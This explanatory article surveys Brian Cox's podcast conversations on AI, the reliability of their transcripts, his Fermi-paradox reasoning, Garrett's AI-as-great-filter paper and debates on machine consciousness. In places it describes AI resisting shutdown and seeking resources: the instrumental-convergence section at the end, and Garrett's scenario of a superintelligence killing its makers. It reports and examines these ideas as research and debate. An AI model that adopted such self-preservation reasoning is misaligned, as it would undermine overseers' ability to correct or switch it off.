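# Brian Cox's podcast conversations on AI risk, including his appearances with Joe Rogan

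## Who is Brian Cox, and where has he talked about AI?

Brian Cox is an English particle physicist and broadcaster, and one of the best-known scientists in Britain. Apple's profile *Brian Cox* says he was born in Oldham, near Manchester, on 3 March 1968. It also mentions his time in D:Ream, the band whose 1993 song "Things Can Only Get Better" reached number one in the UK. He took his degree at the University of Manchester, where he is now Professor of Particle Physics, and he told the American astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson in StarTalk's *Our World of Particles with Brian Cox* that he has never left. For his doctorate, he studied the structure of the proton using an accelerator in Germany. He later worked on small detectors for ATLAS, a large experiment at the European particle physics laboratory CERN, and has since turned to black holes. Most people know him from BBC series such as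 *Wonders of the Solar System* and from his live shows, the last of which drew nearly half a million people over about four years. He is also Professor for Public Engagement in Science at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Metacast's *Brian Cox* (2022) lists both this title and his Manchester professorship.

None of this is AI research, and Cox doesn't pretend otherwise. In StarTalk's *Are We The Universe’s Way of Knowing Itself?*, a later conversation with Tyson and the comedian Chuck Nice, he twice warned that questions about life as computation lay outside his field. He comes to AI as an interested physicist, usually by way of cosmology or of emergence, the appearance in a complex system of properties that its parts lack. (Emergence is also the title of his current live show, which had dates in the UK and Ireland in late 2026, according to Locatelli (2026), in *Professor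 Brian Cox on space, stargazing and travel for his TV shows*.)

A few terms come up repeatedly in these conversations. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Some speakers use a stricter definition, such as Robin Pomeroy, who hosts a podcast for the World Economic Forum and defines AGI as "smarter than humans at just about everything". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so a disaster that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would not qualify.

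The other terms concern the search for life elsewhere. The Great Silence is the observation that searches have found no convincing signal or artefact from another civilisation. This is puzzling because a galaxy so old and so full of planets might be expected to show signs of other civilisations, and the puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The economist Robin Hanson coined the name "great filter" for whatever makes it very unlikely that dead matter becomes a civilisation spreading between the stars. The filter could lie in our past, if life hardly ever gets started, or in our future, if civilisations tend to destroy themselves. A filter in our future would be an existential risk, so a conversation about radio telescopes can lead to one about AI.

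### The recordings

Joe Rogan, an American comedian who records long, loosely structured interviews, has had Cox on his podcast, The Joe Rogan Experience, at least three times. The first two visits are thinly documented, and neither catalogue entry mentions AI. The entry for *Joe Rogan Experience #610* (2015) gives a date, a running time of 150 minutes and a note that Cox would soon tour the United States with *The Infinite Monkey Cage*, the BBC science and comedy programme he presents with the comedian Robin Ince. The entry for *#1233* (2019) gives the same running time. Two unscripted conversations probably did not last exactly the same time, so the figure is best treated as approximate.

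Podcast Mentions' *#1233* (2019) confirms the date of the 2019 episode and lists books that came up in it. Most are about physics, but the list also includes Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The novel features a murderous computer, aliens and a voyage through the solar system, and the list doesn't show which of these Cox and Rogan had in mind. Nothing documented in 2015 or 2019 supports a claim about what Cox then thought of AI.

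The third visit, The Joe Rogan Experience's *#2217*, is much better documented. It opens with Cox explaining black holes for more than a quarter of an hour, covering the photographs of them, the ripples in space and time that their collisions send out, and Stephen Hawking's calculation that they should destroy information. AI comes up later, and the automatic summary by Speak, a transcription company, lists it among the episode's main subjects, alongside human curiosity and the disclosure of unidentified aerial phenomena. Cox discusses the lack of signs of other civilisations in the galaxy, machine intelligence and the danger to humanity at greatest length in this episode.

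In 2025 he gave two more long interviews that touch on AI. One was The Futurists' *Black Holes and our Future* (2025), dated 5 September and hosted by the writer and futurist Brett King. Many listeners heard it as episode 609 of Breaking Banks, a rebroadcast that must have followed quickly, because its introduction refers to a Dubai conference on 22 September as still to come. Most of the hour is about space, including planets around other stars, asteroid mining and telescopes Cox would like to see built. He mentions AI in scattered sentences, mostly towards the end, where he groups it with quantum computing and robotics as a technology that societies are not yet organised to handle.

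The other interview is the StarTalk conversation on emergence. StarTalk Radio's episode listing (2025) gives its date as 2 December 2025 and its length as 104 minutes. The date fits the conversation, in which the speakers discuss the interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS as then passing through the solar system. Cox brings up AGI himself, as a reason why consciousness has become topical, and adds that "we're not there yet". The sustained exchange about language models and machine life comes a little later and lasts perhaps five minutes, judging by the transcript's length. Nice and Tyson then steer him back to quarks.

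Cox has spent far more time on AI as a host than as a guest. *The Infinite Monkey Cage* devoted an edition, "Artificial Intelligence", to the subject in January 2016. Another edition, *The Future of Humanity*, listed the rise of AI with climate change among large problems, and its guests included Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal. Cox also chaired a Royal Society panel called "You and AI". The University of Oxford's *Watch Prof Peter Donnelly speak at Royal Society AI event* (2018) advertised the panel as available online that December.

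The most recent of these is *Can We Harness A.I. For Good?* (2025), an episode of A Question of Science in which Cox put audience questions to Adrian Weller and Neil Lawrence, both machine-learning researchers from Cambridge, the novelist Jeanette Winterson, and Steph Wright, who heads the Scottish AI Alliance. They discussed who controls the technology and whether it creates new problems or amplifies old ones. BBC Studios makes the series for the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London. The institute's *Listen and subscribe to our podcast* (2025) announced the first episodes on 16 September 2025. The institute's *A Question of Science* trails a second series, which will cover AI in medicine.

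Cox told Tyson that his part at the Crick was simply to chair and ask questions, which are poor evidence of his own opinions. The programmes that cover AI most are therefore the least useful for learning what he believes. His views have to come from the interviews, where he divides his time between AI and black holes.

| Date | Recording | Cox's part | How much concerns AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
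| 9 February 2015, about 150 minutes | The Joe Rogan Experience #610 | Guest of Joe Rogan | Nothing documented |
| January 2016 | *The Infinite Monkey Cage*, "Artificial Intelligence" | Co-host with Robin Ince | All of it |
| 2018 | Royal Society panel, "You and AI" | Chair | All of it |
| 28 January 2019, about 150 minutes | The Joe Rogan Experience #1233 | Guest of Joe Rogan | Nothing documented |
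| 24 October 2024 | The Joe Rogan Experience #2217 | Guest of Joe Rogan | A main subject, after a long opening on black holes |
| 5 September 2025 | The Futurists, later Breaking Banks 609 | Guest of Brett King | Scattered remarks |
| 2025 | A Question of Science, "Can We Harness A.I. For Good?" | Chair | All of it |
| 2 December 2025, 104 minutes | StarTalk | Guest of Neil deGrasse Tyson and Chuck Nice | About five minutes |

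In 2026, Cox has talked about AI less on podcasts than in print. The headline of The Guardian's *Brian Cox* (2026), an April interview, quotes him as saying "We don't know how powerful AI is going to become". In the interview, he compared AI with quantum computing, another technology whose timetable experts disagree about. Begin Again with Davina McCall's *Professor Brian Cox* (2026), a 92-minute conversation from July, covers death, spirituality, quantum computers and his years in rock bands, but its chapter list has no segment on AI.

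### The other Brian Cox

Searches for these recordings also turn up a Scottish actor of the same name, the star of the television drama *Succession* and a frequent podcast guest. StationLM's *Brian Cox*, an automatic index of podcast appearances, mixes up the two men. It describes its subject as an astrophysicist but credits him with several interviews promoting *Glenrothan*, a film the actor directed. A mention of physics doesn't reliably identify the physicist either. The comedy podcast *Off Menu* had the actor on in April 2026, and the blurb, reproduced in his profile on Apple, includes the question of whether he thinks dark matter is evil, presumably as a joke about the shared name.

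It is unclear whether SmartLess' *Brian Cox* (2026), a 61-minute episode of 2 March 2026, features the actor or the presenter of *Wonders of the Solar System*. The blurb uses the phrases "wonder-world" and "the great Brian Cox", which would suit the presenter, but it gives no profession. StationLM's entry for a different podcast, from April, mentions Cox as a recent guest on "Smart List", apparently a mishearing of SmartLess, and connects him with "network testing", the stage at which television executives vet actors for a part. This is weak evidence for the actor, because StationLM's index does not distinguish between the two men. Nothing connects the episode with AI, so it does not belong in the list above.

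### How far to trust the transcripts

At least three transcripts of the 2024 Rogan episode are in circulation. All are machine-made, one has no speaker labels, and their wording differs in places. Speak's version has labels, but it repeatedly has "ai" in place of ordinary words. In Cox's account of falling into a black hole, the end of time becomes "the end of ai". The same error replaces "light" and the "Horizon" in Event Horizon Telescope, so a keyword search returns many passages that have nothing to do with artificial intelligence. The time stamps also run about 80 seconds late because the transcript starts with an advertisement.

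The speaker labels are helpful but sometimes wrong. Early in the episode, Rogan starts to ask how physicists study a black hole, but the second half of his question appears under Cox's label, joined to the answer. A few minutes later, Rogan suggests that somebody might one day recover the information from a burnt notebook, "a million years from now", and the software attributes those last words to Cox. Such errors could do more harm in a discussion of whether machines will replace people, where readers could mistake Rogan's speculation for Cox's forecast.

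The StarTalk transcript has three voices and no labels, so the reader has to work out who is talking from the context. Tyson or Nice, not Cox, says that if life is really computation, then we may have "stumbled into the creation of life that will replace us", though out of context the remark could be mistaken for Cox's prediction. The speaker who replies half-agrees, says the topic is outside his area, and goes straight on to describe his work with the Crick, which identifies him as Cox. A complaint that talking to a language model feels like looking into vacuous eyes also reads as a host's reaction, because it follows Cox's report of what some neuroscientists think. The software also mistranscribed some terms. A Turing machine, the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in the 1930s, appears as a "touring machine", and ChatGPT seems to have become "chatting pizza".

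The raw transcript of Breaking Banks appears below a summary that quotes Cox. Some of the quotations match the transcript word for word, but others reword what he said or drop its context. In one of the reworded quotations, he says that the worst idea our civilisation ever had is that resources are limited. In the transcript, he is repeating a favourite saying of Robert Zubrin, an advocate of settling Mars. He notes that Zubrin means to provoke, but then agrees with much of it.

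In the summary, Cox also calls for global frameworks on climate change, pandemics and "AGI alignment", the problem of getting a very capable AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The transcript has no speaker labels, but the remark about AGI and alignment seems to interrupt Cox's list. When he repeats his examples, he names the climate, disease and the management of space, but not AGI. King, the host, raises AGI elsewhere in the conversation, so the remark is more likely his. Cox does talk about AI and AGI himself a few minutes later, so the subject does interest him, but the policy demand in the summary probably came from King.

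Cox told Tyson about a Crick panel on AI that divided the neuroscientists from the computer scientists, with the neuroscientists dismissing language models as shufflers of symbols. However, the published line-up for the AI edition includes no neuroscientist. Such an argument seems more likely to have happened at another edition in the series, "What is consciousness?", which appears in an episode list from the Francis Crick Institute (2025). Cox may be combining his memories of the two events.

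## Does Cox think AI explains why the galaxy is silent?

Nothing in Cox's interviews suggests that he thinks so. In the 2024 episode, AI is part of the reason the Great Silence puzzles him. He guesses that the galaxy is silent because complex life almost never evolves.

### The argument of 2024

Cox sets out the argument between about 19 and 39 minutes into the episode and returns to it shortly before two and a half hours. He begins by saying that AGI may be two years away or fifty, but is probably not 10,000 years away. The difference between two years and fifty matters a great deal to people alive now, but even 10,000 years is a very short time in the history of a galaxy. On that timescale, if our case is typical, a civilisation that learns to build computers will have thinking machines almost immediately afterwards.

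A civilisation with such machines would send them to the stars. Machines need no food or air and can sit dormant for a thousand years, so the silence can't be explained by the common argument that the journeys take too long for living crews. If one civilisation anywhere in the galaxy had done this at almost any time in the past, its machines could be everywhere by now, but astronomers see no sign of them. Cox infers that such civilisations hardly ever arise, and suggests there may be one per galaxy, or none.

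His evidence is the history of the Earth, where life was single-celled for more than three billion years. If evolution usually needs that long to produce complex life, many planets may lose their oceans or stable climates first, and life there would never get beyond microbes.

He also concedes that a probe need not be large, and that one the size of a phone could be in the solar system without anybody noticing. This weakens the argument, because the silence is then much stronger evidence against large, conspicuous machines than against small ones.

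A year later Cox was more guarded. In the interview that Breaking Banks rebroadcast, he said repeatedly that we don't know how common life is, and he did not repeat his guess about complex life. He said that life was present on Earth by perhaps 3.8 billion years ago, fairly soon after the planet formed, which might mean that life starts easily. But he also said that nobody has seen any trace of an advanced civilisation, though astronomers haven't looked very deeply or for very long. He described visiting Frank Drake, a pioneer of the search for alien signals, shortly before Drake died. Drake had expected the first radio telescopes to pick up conversations between civilisations, and the silence greatly surprised him, but he still thought there should be several civilisations in the galaxy far ahead of ours.

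Cox doesn't call AI a filter in either conversation. He comes closest near the end of the 2025 interview, when King asks about the world in 2050 and Cox begins his answer with "if we make it intact". He goes on to describe the danger of political failure in the face of several powerful technologies and doesn't connect it with the silence, though his opening words could be read as describing a filter. A host made the StarTalk remark about "life that will replace us", and nothing documented from 2015 or 2019 addresses the question.

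### How long would a probe take?

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across and more than 13 billion years old. A probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light, or about 3,000 kilometres per second, would cross it in 10 million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. That speed is ambitious, but the argument also holds for much slower craft.

| Speed of probe | Time to cross the galaxy | Crossings possible in 13 billion years |
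| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 km per second, about the speed of Voyager 1 | 1.8 billion years | 7 |
| 0.1% of light speed | 100 million years | 130 |
| 1% of light speed | 10 million years | 1,300 |
| 10% of light speed | 1 million years | 13,000 |

Filling the galaxy would take longer than crossing it, because the machines would have to stop and build copies of themselves. Suppose they travel in hops of ten light years at 1% of light speed and spend 10,000 years at each stop. The wave of probes would then cross the galaxy in about 110 million years, still under 1% of the galaxy's age. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) found published estimates for settling the galaxy that ranged from under a million years to 10 billion, with most around 10 million.

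A civilisation would also need only a small head start. If a planet formed earlier than the Earth by 1% of the Earth's age, and its life developed at the same pace, its inhabitants would be 45 million years ahead of us. That is long enough to cross the galaxy four times at 1% of light speed. So travel time can't explain the silence, unless interstellar flight is far harder than it looks.

### Where Cox's guess falls on the great filter

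Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, treated the silence as a fact about probabilities. He listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation spreading across the universe:

1. the right star system
2. a molecule that reproduces
3. simple cells
4. complex cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. where we are now
9. a "colonization explosion"

If p₁ is the chance of completing the first step, p₂ the chance of completing the second once the first is done, and so on, then the chance that a given star gets all the way is

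P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₉.

Hanson counted about a billion trillion (10²¹) stars in the part of the universe whose past we could have seen. None appears to have produced a visible expansion, so P can't be much more than one in 10²¹. The great filter is whatever makes P so small. No single step has to be that unlikely. Hanson pointed out that if the process is divided more finely, into eleven steps, an average chance of one in a hundred for each would be enough, since that gives one in 10²².

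The silence determines only the size of the product, so if some steps are easy, others must be hard. If one star in a million produced a civilisation like ours, there would have been 10¹⁵ of them, and practically every one must have failed at the last step, so our own chances would be dreadful. If the improbable step was the first cell or the first animal, we have already passed it, and we can infer little about our future from the silence. This is why Hanson regarded evidence of extraterrestrials as probably bad news.

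Cox's guess falls in the middle of the list, around steps four to six. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) says that a filter behind us makes humanity "rare and lucky". Hanson also leaned toward a filter behind us, because he thought the evolution of life and intelligence was the least understood part of the story.

Cox told King that he wants dedicated biology missions to Europa, Jupiter's icy moon. Finding microbes there that arose independently of life on Earth would suggest that the first three steps are easy and that the filter comes later. That would largely fit Cox's position, because he already suspects that microbes may be common, but an independently evolved animal would be much harder to reconcile with it.

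Cox's figure of one civilisation per galaxy implies about ten billion civilisations among Hanson's 10²¹ stars, assuming 100 billion stars to a galaxy. Hanson pointed out that even if life evolves only once per galaxy, someone has to explain why no expansion has arrived from another galaxy. Cox was talking about probes within the Milky Way, and his figure is low enough to explain their absence. But it doesn't account for the whole filter unless travel between galaxies is practically impossible. His other suggestion, that a typical galaxy has no civilisation at all, accounts for more of it.

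### Garrett's case that AI is the filter

Cox did not argue that AI may explain the galaxy's silence, but Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics at Cox's own university, Manchester, had published that argument four months before Cox spoke with Rogan. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, assumed that other civilisations arise in the galaxy and that all of them develop AI early in their technical history. In *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, an article for a general audience in The Conversation, he described artificial superintelligence, or AI that surpasses human intelligence, as a possible "formidable bottleneck".

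He described two routes to disaster. In the first, rival groups turn AI into a weapon before it becomes superintelligent, and machines that decide faster than people can follow escalate a conflict into nuclear war. In the second, a superintelligence has no use for its makers and gets rid of them because they take up energy and space, perhaps by releasing an engineered virus. A species living on several planets might survive either disaster. But AI improves quickly because it is mainly a problem of computation, while settling another planet is limited by energy, materials and the frailty of bodies. Garrett expects AI to advance faster than settlement almost everywhere, which would leave a civilisation only 100 to 200 years to send out signals.

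He put this lifetime into the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy (N) by multiplying the rate at which they appear by how long they last (L). He set the astronomical terms at 0.1 and the chances of life, intelligence and technology at an optimistic 0.1. This gives N = 0.01 × L, which works out to one or two civilisations in the galaxy at any time. Two civilisations could easily miss each other, so the result is consistent with radio searches having found nothing.

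The same equation also creates a difficulty. A rate of 0.01 a year means one new civilisation every century, or 100 million over ten billion years, and AI has to stop every one of them before they send out anything durable. Sandberg and colleagues made the general point that a mechanism destroying 99% of civilisations would do little to resolve the paradox. Such a mechanism would leave a million of Garrett's 100 million.

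### Why the machines should be visible

AI is also an odd candidate for a filter because it can outlive the civilisation it destroys. A plague or a nuclear war may leave nothing behind, but a superintelligence that has killed its makers is still there, with its own uses for matter and energy. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) concluded that if hostile AI had ended many civilisations, we should see their machines spreading across the universe, or they would already have destroyed us. Neither has happened. Hostile AI might still kill everyone on Earth, but it would not explain why we see no sign of other civilisations.

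Garrett raised part of this objection himself. He wrote that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. He took the absence of such civilisations as further support for a filter, and concluded that the biological and machine civilisations perish together. Nuclear war might destroy both, but his second route, in which the superintelligence wins, needs another reason why the superintelligence then dies out or doesn't spread.

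Several writers have proposed reasons of this kind. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What if post-singularity civilizations expand at the speed of light* pointed out that an AI might want nothing from outside its own solar system, for instance if it only stimulated its own reward signal. The title raises another possibility, that we would first see machines expanding at light speed only when they reached us. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) proposed that machine intelligences are everywhere but too efficient and thinly spread to leave a detectable trace. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) instead proposed that machines never become conscious and remain tools, so they die out with the people who use them.

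These proposals have to hold for every AI, or nearly every one, because a single AI could expand even if a million others stayed home. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes a related argument against the idea that rational AIs would never expand. What counts as rational depends on the goal, and an AI whose goal was to preserve knowledge or observe rare life would have good reason to send out quiet probes. The paper accepts that AI may be dangerous, but argues that once a civilisation survives that danger, the lack of even quiet probes becomes hard to explain.

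Cox assumes that a civilisation with AGI would send machines to the stars, which puts him on the side of these critics of AI as a filter. If machines travel so well, a civilisation they have taken over should be at least as visible as one that has kept control of them. But his small probes fit the idea of quiet expansion better than they fit his own conclusion. A phone-sized probe could be in the solar system without our noticing, so the fact that we haven't seen one is weak evidence that nobody sent one. Hanson would answer that competition rewards whoever uses the most resources, so some descendants of the quiet travellers would eventually do something conspicuous, such as taking apart an asteroid belt. That seems plausible over millions of years, but it is a claim about alien economics, and Cox's argument depends on it or something like it.

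### What can one planet tell us?

His conclusion that we may be alone in the galaxy is easier to defend than his reason for it. Sandberg and colleagues, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the Fermi paradox comes largely from using single best guesses for numbers that nobody knows. They illustrated this with nine factors, each anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If you set every factor to its average of 0.1, one star in a billion has a civilisation, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations, and an empty galaxy is practically impossible. If you let each factor vary over its range, the galaxy turns out empty about 21% of the time, because a few factors sometimes come out very small together.

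Using ranges meant to reflect actual scientific knowledge, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 52% before taking the silence into account. The silence raises that to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on what one thinks it rules out. A failed radio search of 1,000 stars hardly changes the figure. The 99.6% comes from assuming that civilisations settle the galaxy and that none has reached us. Cox's confidence that civilisations are rare therefore depends heavily on his premise about travelling machines, and his concession about small probes moves the estimate back towards the lower end of the range.

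They also concluded, like Cox, that the improbable step is probably in our past. But most of the uncertainty in their model is about the origin of life capable of further evolution. They gave the later step to intelligence a probability between one in a thousand and certainty. Cox suspects that life starts easily and that the later steps are hard. If he is right that it starts easily, much of the uncertainty that made an empty galaxy plausible disappears, and complex cells and animals would have to be very improbable to explain the silence.

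Hanson's model of "hard steps", which builds on work by the physicist Brandon Carter, suggests that we can learn surprisingly little about how unlikely complex life was from the three billion years that life stayed single-celled. Hanson imagined someone with an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Most attempts fail, but in the rare successful ones, the last three locks take 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average. The last lock is a hundred times harder than the third but takes hardly any longer, because an attempt that spent more time on it would have run out of time.

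We are like someone who has opened all five locks, because only planets where every step succeeded in time have observers. A long wait for complex life suggests that the step was not easy, but we can't tell from it whether the step succeeds on one planet in ten or one in a billion. The same problem affects Cox's observation that life began early. We would expect an early start if life begins easily, but observers might also see one on the rare planets where a very difficult step happened to go well.

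A more direct challenge comes from geology. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may be no hard steps. Complex cells probably needed some oxygen to evolve, and the atmosphere had almost none for roughly the first half of the Earth's history. People need at least half of today's level, which became reliable only about 400 million years ago. On this account, much of Cox's three billion years passed before there was enough oxygen, and evolution may have moved reasonably quickly once there was.

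Complex cells seem to have arisen only once, which could be because their origin took extraordinary luck, but Mills and colleagues gave two other explanations. Rival lineages may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils, or the first to succeed may have taken all the available room and prevented any others. They cited an amoeba, *Paulinella*, whose ancestors acquired a light-harvesting bacterium about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done something similar. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would almost certainly think that cells had acquired a light-harvesting bacterium in this way only once.

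They did not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and Cox could still be right under their alternative. The build-up of oxygen may be improbable, or may take too long on most planets, in which case complex life would be rare for geological reasons. If oxygen usually does build up in time, his main evidence is much weaker, and the filter may come later than he thinks. For now, the Earth's history is compatible with both accounts. Evidence from a single planet can't support much more than a guess, which is what Cox calls his view.

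### The island of meaning

Cox draws a moral from rarity that he took to politicians. In the 2024 episode, he describes the message he gave to world leaders at the Glasgow climate summit of 2021, in which he called the Earth a possible "island of meaning" in the galaxy. Meaning, as he sees it, is an emergent property: it exists because living things that can think find things meaningful. If the Earth is the only place in the galaxy where such beings evolved, leaders who allow civilisation to be destroyed would be removing meaning from the whole galaxy. (Whether a machine could carry it on is a separate matter.)

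The message depends only on a reasonable chance that we are alone, so it could hold even if Cox is wrong about complex cells. Even the 30% chance that Sandberg and colleagues obtained by recombining other researchers' published estimates would be enough. We also don't have to be alone for ever, since a civilisation that arises a billion years from now on the other side of the galaxy would be no help to us.

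Cox has changed his mind about how much there is to lose. He used to think of life as a brief episode in a universe that would long outlast it, but he says that reading David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, made him reconsider. Deutsch argues that there is no fixed limit to what intelligent beings can learn, or to what they can do with matter as a result, so life need not remain small, short-lived and confined to the surface of a planet. Speaking to King in 2025, Cox similarly suggested that once people live on several planets and travel between stars, "We pretty much become immortal as a civilization".

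## Does Cox think a machine could be conscious and have motives of its own?

Cox seems to think a machine could be conscious and have motives of its own, but he hasn't argued for either view at length. He says more about machine intelligence than about machine experience, and he offers his view of machine motives as a guess, in reply to Rogan. He is much more certain of the more basic claim that human beings are physical objects with no soul directing them.

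### No room for a soul

In the 2019 episode, Cox told Rogan that experiments had ruled out the soul. Vij (2024), in *Professor Brian Cox says there's something he's 'ruled out'*, quotes enough of the conversation to set out the steps:

1. An arm consists of electrons, protons and neutrons.
2. If a soul moves the arm, it must interact strongly with those particles.
3. Physicists have measured precisely how matter interacts, and they know of four forces: gravity, electromagnetism, and the strong and weak nuclear forces. They have never detected a fifth.
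4. So nothing else is moving the arm, or its influence is "extremely subtle" and would need a very contrived theory.

He made the same case to Tyson on a BBC programme, which CrossExamined's *Brian Cox, Souls, & the Large Hadron Collider* quotes at length. There he added that the missing ingredient would have to have gone undetected at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest accelerator, and that this was "almost inconceivable" at the energies found in our bodies. The reactions that power a muscle release less than one electronvolt per molecule, while the collider smashes protons together at about 13 trillion electronvolts. Physicists understand the behaviour of electrons and nuclei extremely well at the low energies where a soul would have to act.

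Cox's argument is that if a soul changes where the electrons in an arm go, those electrons must depart from the behaviour physicists have measured. CrossExamined, a Christian apologetics site, objects that Cox is wrong to look for an "energy source" because believers take the soul to be immaterial. But his argument applies to anything that moves the electrons, whatever it consists of. A believer could reply that the soul never pushes particles, but would then have to explain how a decision moves an arm.

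Robert Verrill, a Dominican friar with a background in mathematical physics, gave a better answer in *Brian Cox isn’t right about souls* (The Catholic Herald, 2021). For Thomas Aquinas, the soul is the "form" of a living thing, the principle that makes it the kind of thing it is. There is no fifth force to detect, so Cox's argument doesn't apply to a soul of that sort. Verrill also claimed that physics can't account for rational thought, because we can imagine a physical law being broken but can't imagine 2 + 2 failing to equal 4. This is less persuasive, because a physical device can work out a sum whose answer is certain. A pocket calculator gets 4 by ordinary electronics, and if it broke and showed 5, 2 + 2 would still equal 4.

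Cox's 2019 argument removes one reason for thinking that machines could never be conscious, though he wasn't talking about machines at the time. If people are conscious without souls, a machine's lack of a soul doesn't rule out consciousness. But consciousness might still depend on something physical that brains have and computers don't.

### From neurons to silicon

About 40 minutes into the 2024 episode, Cox says he sees no fundamental difference between an intelligence in silicon and our own, though he grants that having a body matters. This is close to substrate independence, the view that a mind depends on how a system is organised rather than what it is made of.

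He explained his reasoning more fully on StarTalk a year later, where he called consciousness "weakly emergent". A weakly emergent property follows from the underlying laws, even if nobody could work it out in practice. Tyson suggested the gas laws as a counterexample, and the answer was that you could derive them in principle by tracking every molecule, though that would be silly when pressure and temperature are enough. Cox doesn't believe in strongly emergent properties, which no simulation of the underlying laws could reproduce. He thinks a powerful enough computer could model a human brain, but admits that nobody knows how the brain produces consciousness.

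He also described work from a Google research group in which random code, left to run under a few simple rules, eventually produced sequences that copied themselves. He said one could argue that life is really computing and that DNA is just how it happens to be done on Earth.

Cox then repeated an argument against machine understanding that he remembered a neuroscientist making on the Crick's AI panel, and that he attributed to the philosopher John Searle. In it, an immortal person is locked in a room. Someone pushes a symbol under the door, and the person gets food for pushing the right one back. Then two symbols arrive, then three. Given almost unlimited time, the person could learn to carry on a conversation without understanding any of it. According to the argument, a language model is in the same position. A computer scientist on the panel had replied that people may be doing nothing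 more than this themselves, and Cox added that this was presumably true of a single neuron.

Cox's remark about neurons fits his view of emergence. Water is wet although no single water molecule is, and a brain could understand English although none of its cells do. The person in the room might likewise be only one part of a larger system that understands. This answers Searle's claim that such a system can't understand, but it gives no positive reason to think that a language model does.

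### Seth's case for living matter

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has taken part in two of Cox's programmes on these questions. He and the roboticist Alan Winfield were guests on the 2016 AI edition of *The Infinite Monkey Cage*, and Seth was on the panel in the Francis Crick Institute's *What is consciousness?* (2025). Between those appearances, doubts about conscious machines became a large part of Seth's public work. His essay "The mythology of conscious AI" won the 2025 Berggruen Prize Essay Competition, according to the Royal Institution's *The science of consciousness*.

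At the Crick, Seth called substrate independence "a very, very big assumption", plausible only to someone who already thinks the brain is a computer. He thinks the comparison is a useful metaphor that people have come to take literally. You can move a program from one computer to another because software and hardware are separate, but he sees no such sharp division in a brain. He also distinguishes intelligence, the ability to do things, from consciousness, which is about what it feels like to be something. In a TED talk covered in the University of Sussex's *Conscious machines?*, he said that a being doesn't need great intelligence to suffer, but it probably does need to be alive.

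Seth's view doesn't require a soul, because a living cell obeys the same four forces as a microchip. Cox could therefore keep every step of his 2019 argument and still agree with Seth. Seth also agrees with Cox that a computer can model a brain, but says the model might be no more conscious than a simulated storm is wet.

The comparison with a storm works if consciousness resembles rain, but some things are still real when simulated. A simulated calculator really adds, and Steve Fleming, a neuroscientist at University College London who sat beside Seth on the panel, made the same point with chess and Go. Nobody says a computer merely simulates playing chess, because it really beats people. If consciousness is also something a system does, Fleming sees no reason why silicon couldn't do it. He thinks people are wrong to call today's systems conscious, but expects them to be right eventually,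 once machines combine several senses, exist continuously in time and have goals of their own.

The disagreement is over whether simulating consciousness would produce it, as a computer playing chess really plays chess, or would not, as simulated rain makes nothing wet. There is no agreed theory to settle it. Seth's argument shows that Cox's physicalism isn't enough to establish that conscious machines are possible. It doesn't show that they are impossible, and Seth said himself that he can't know. Cox's remark that the body matters brings him slightly closer to Seth, but a robot has a body too, and Seth's point is more about metabolism and evolution than about having limbs.

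Cox could also answer Seth with the idea of life as computing. If self-copying code counts as alive, a machine might meet Seth's condition without any biology. But such code doesn't have to feed itself or repair its body, and it stops only when somebody switches off the computer. Seth, who calls consciousness "a property of our biological life", would presumably say that the code lacks what consciousness requires.

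Others on the panel doubted that the question has a yes-or-no answer. The psychiatrist Katharina Schmack compared AI with viruses, which reproduce but have no metabolism of their own. Biologists accept that a virus has some features of life and lacks others, and she expects AI to fall somewhere between conscious and not conscious in a similar way. The podcaster Alex O'Connor asked how many ChatGPTs there would be if ChatGPT were conscious. It can commiserate with one user while congratulating another, so either one mind would feel both things at once or each conversation would have its own mind.

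Cox, who was chairing, challenged Seth only once. Seth had warned that people might come to care more about "a hunk of silicon and code" than about animals or other humans who deserve their concern. Cox pointed out that this argument assumes the machines aren't conscious, and Seth agreed. It was a fair point for a chairman to raise, but it would also occur naturally to someone who suspects that machines could be conscious.

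### Would a superintelligence want anything?

In the 2024 episode, Rogan doubts that a superintelligence would have motives. He argues that desire comes from biology. Animals want food, sex and safety because evolution favoured those that did, and a machine without that history might want nothing. Cox replies that curiosity and the wish to survive may be part of intelligence itself.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a paper on AI safety, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources unless its makers took great care. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources.

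The reasoning doesn't depend on biology. A machine that cares only about reaching some goal does better by staying on whenever the goal is more likely to be reached if it keeps running than if somebody switches it off. This is true of most goals, from curing a disease to counting grains of sand, because a machine that is off can't work on anything. Exceptions include a task that is already finished, or one that a newer machine would do better.

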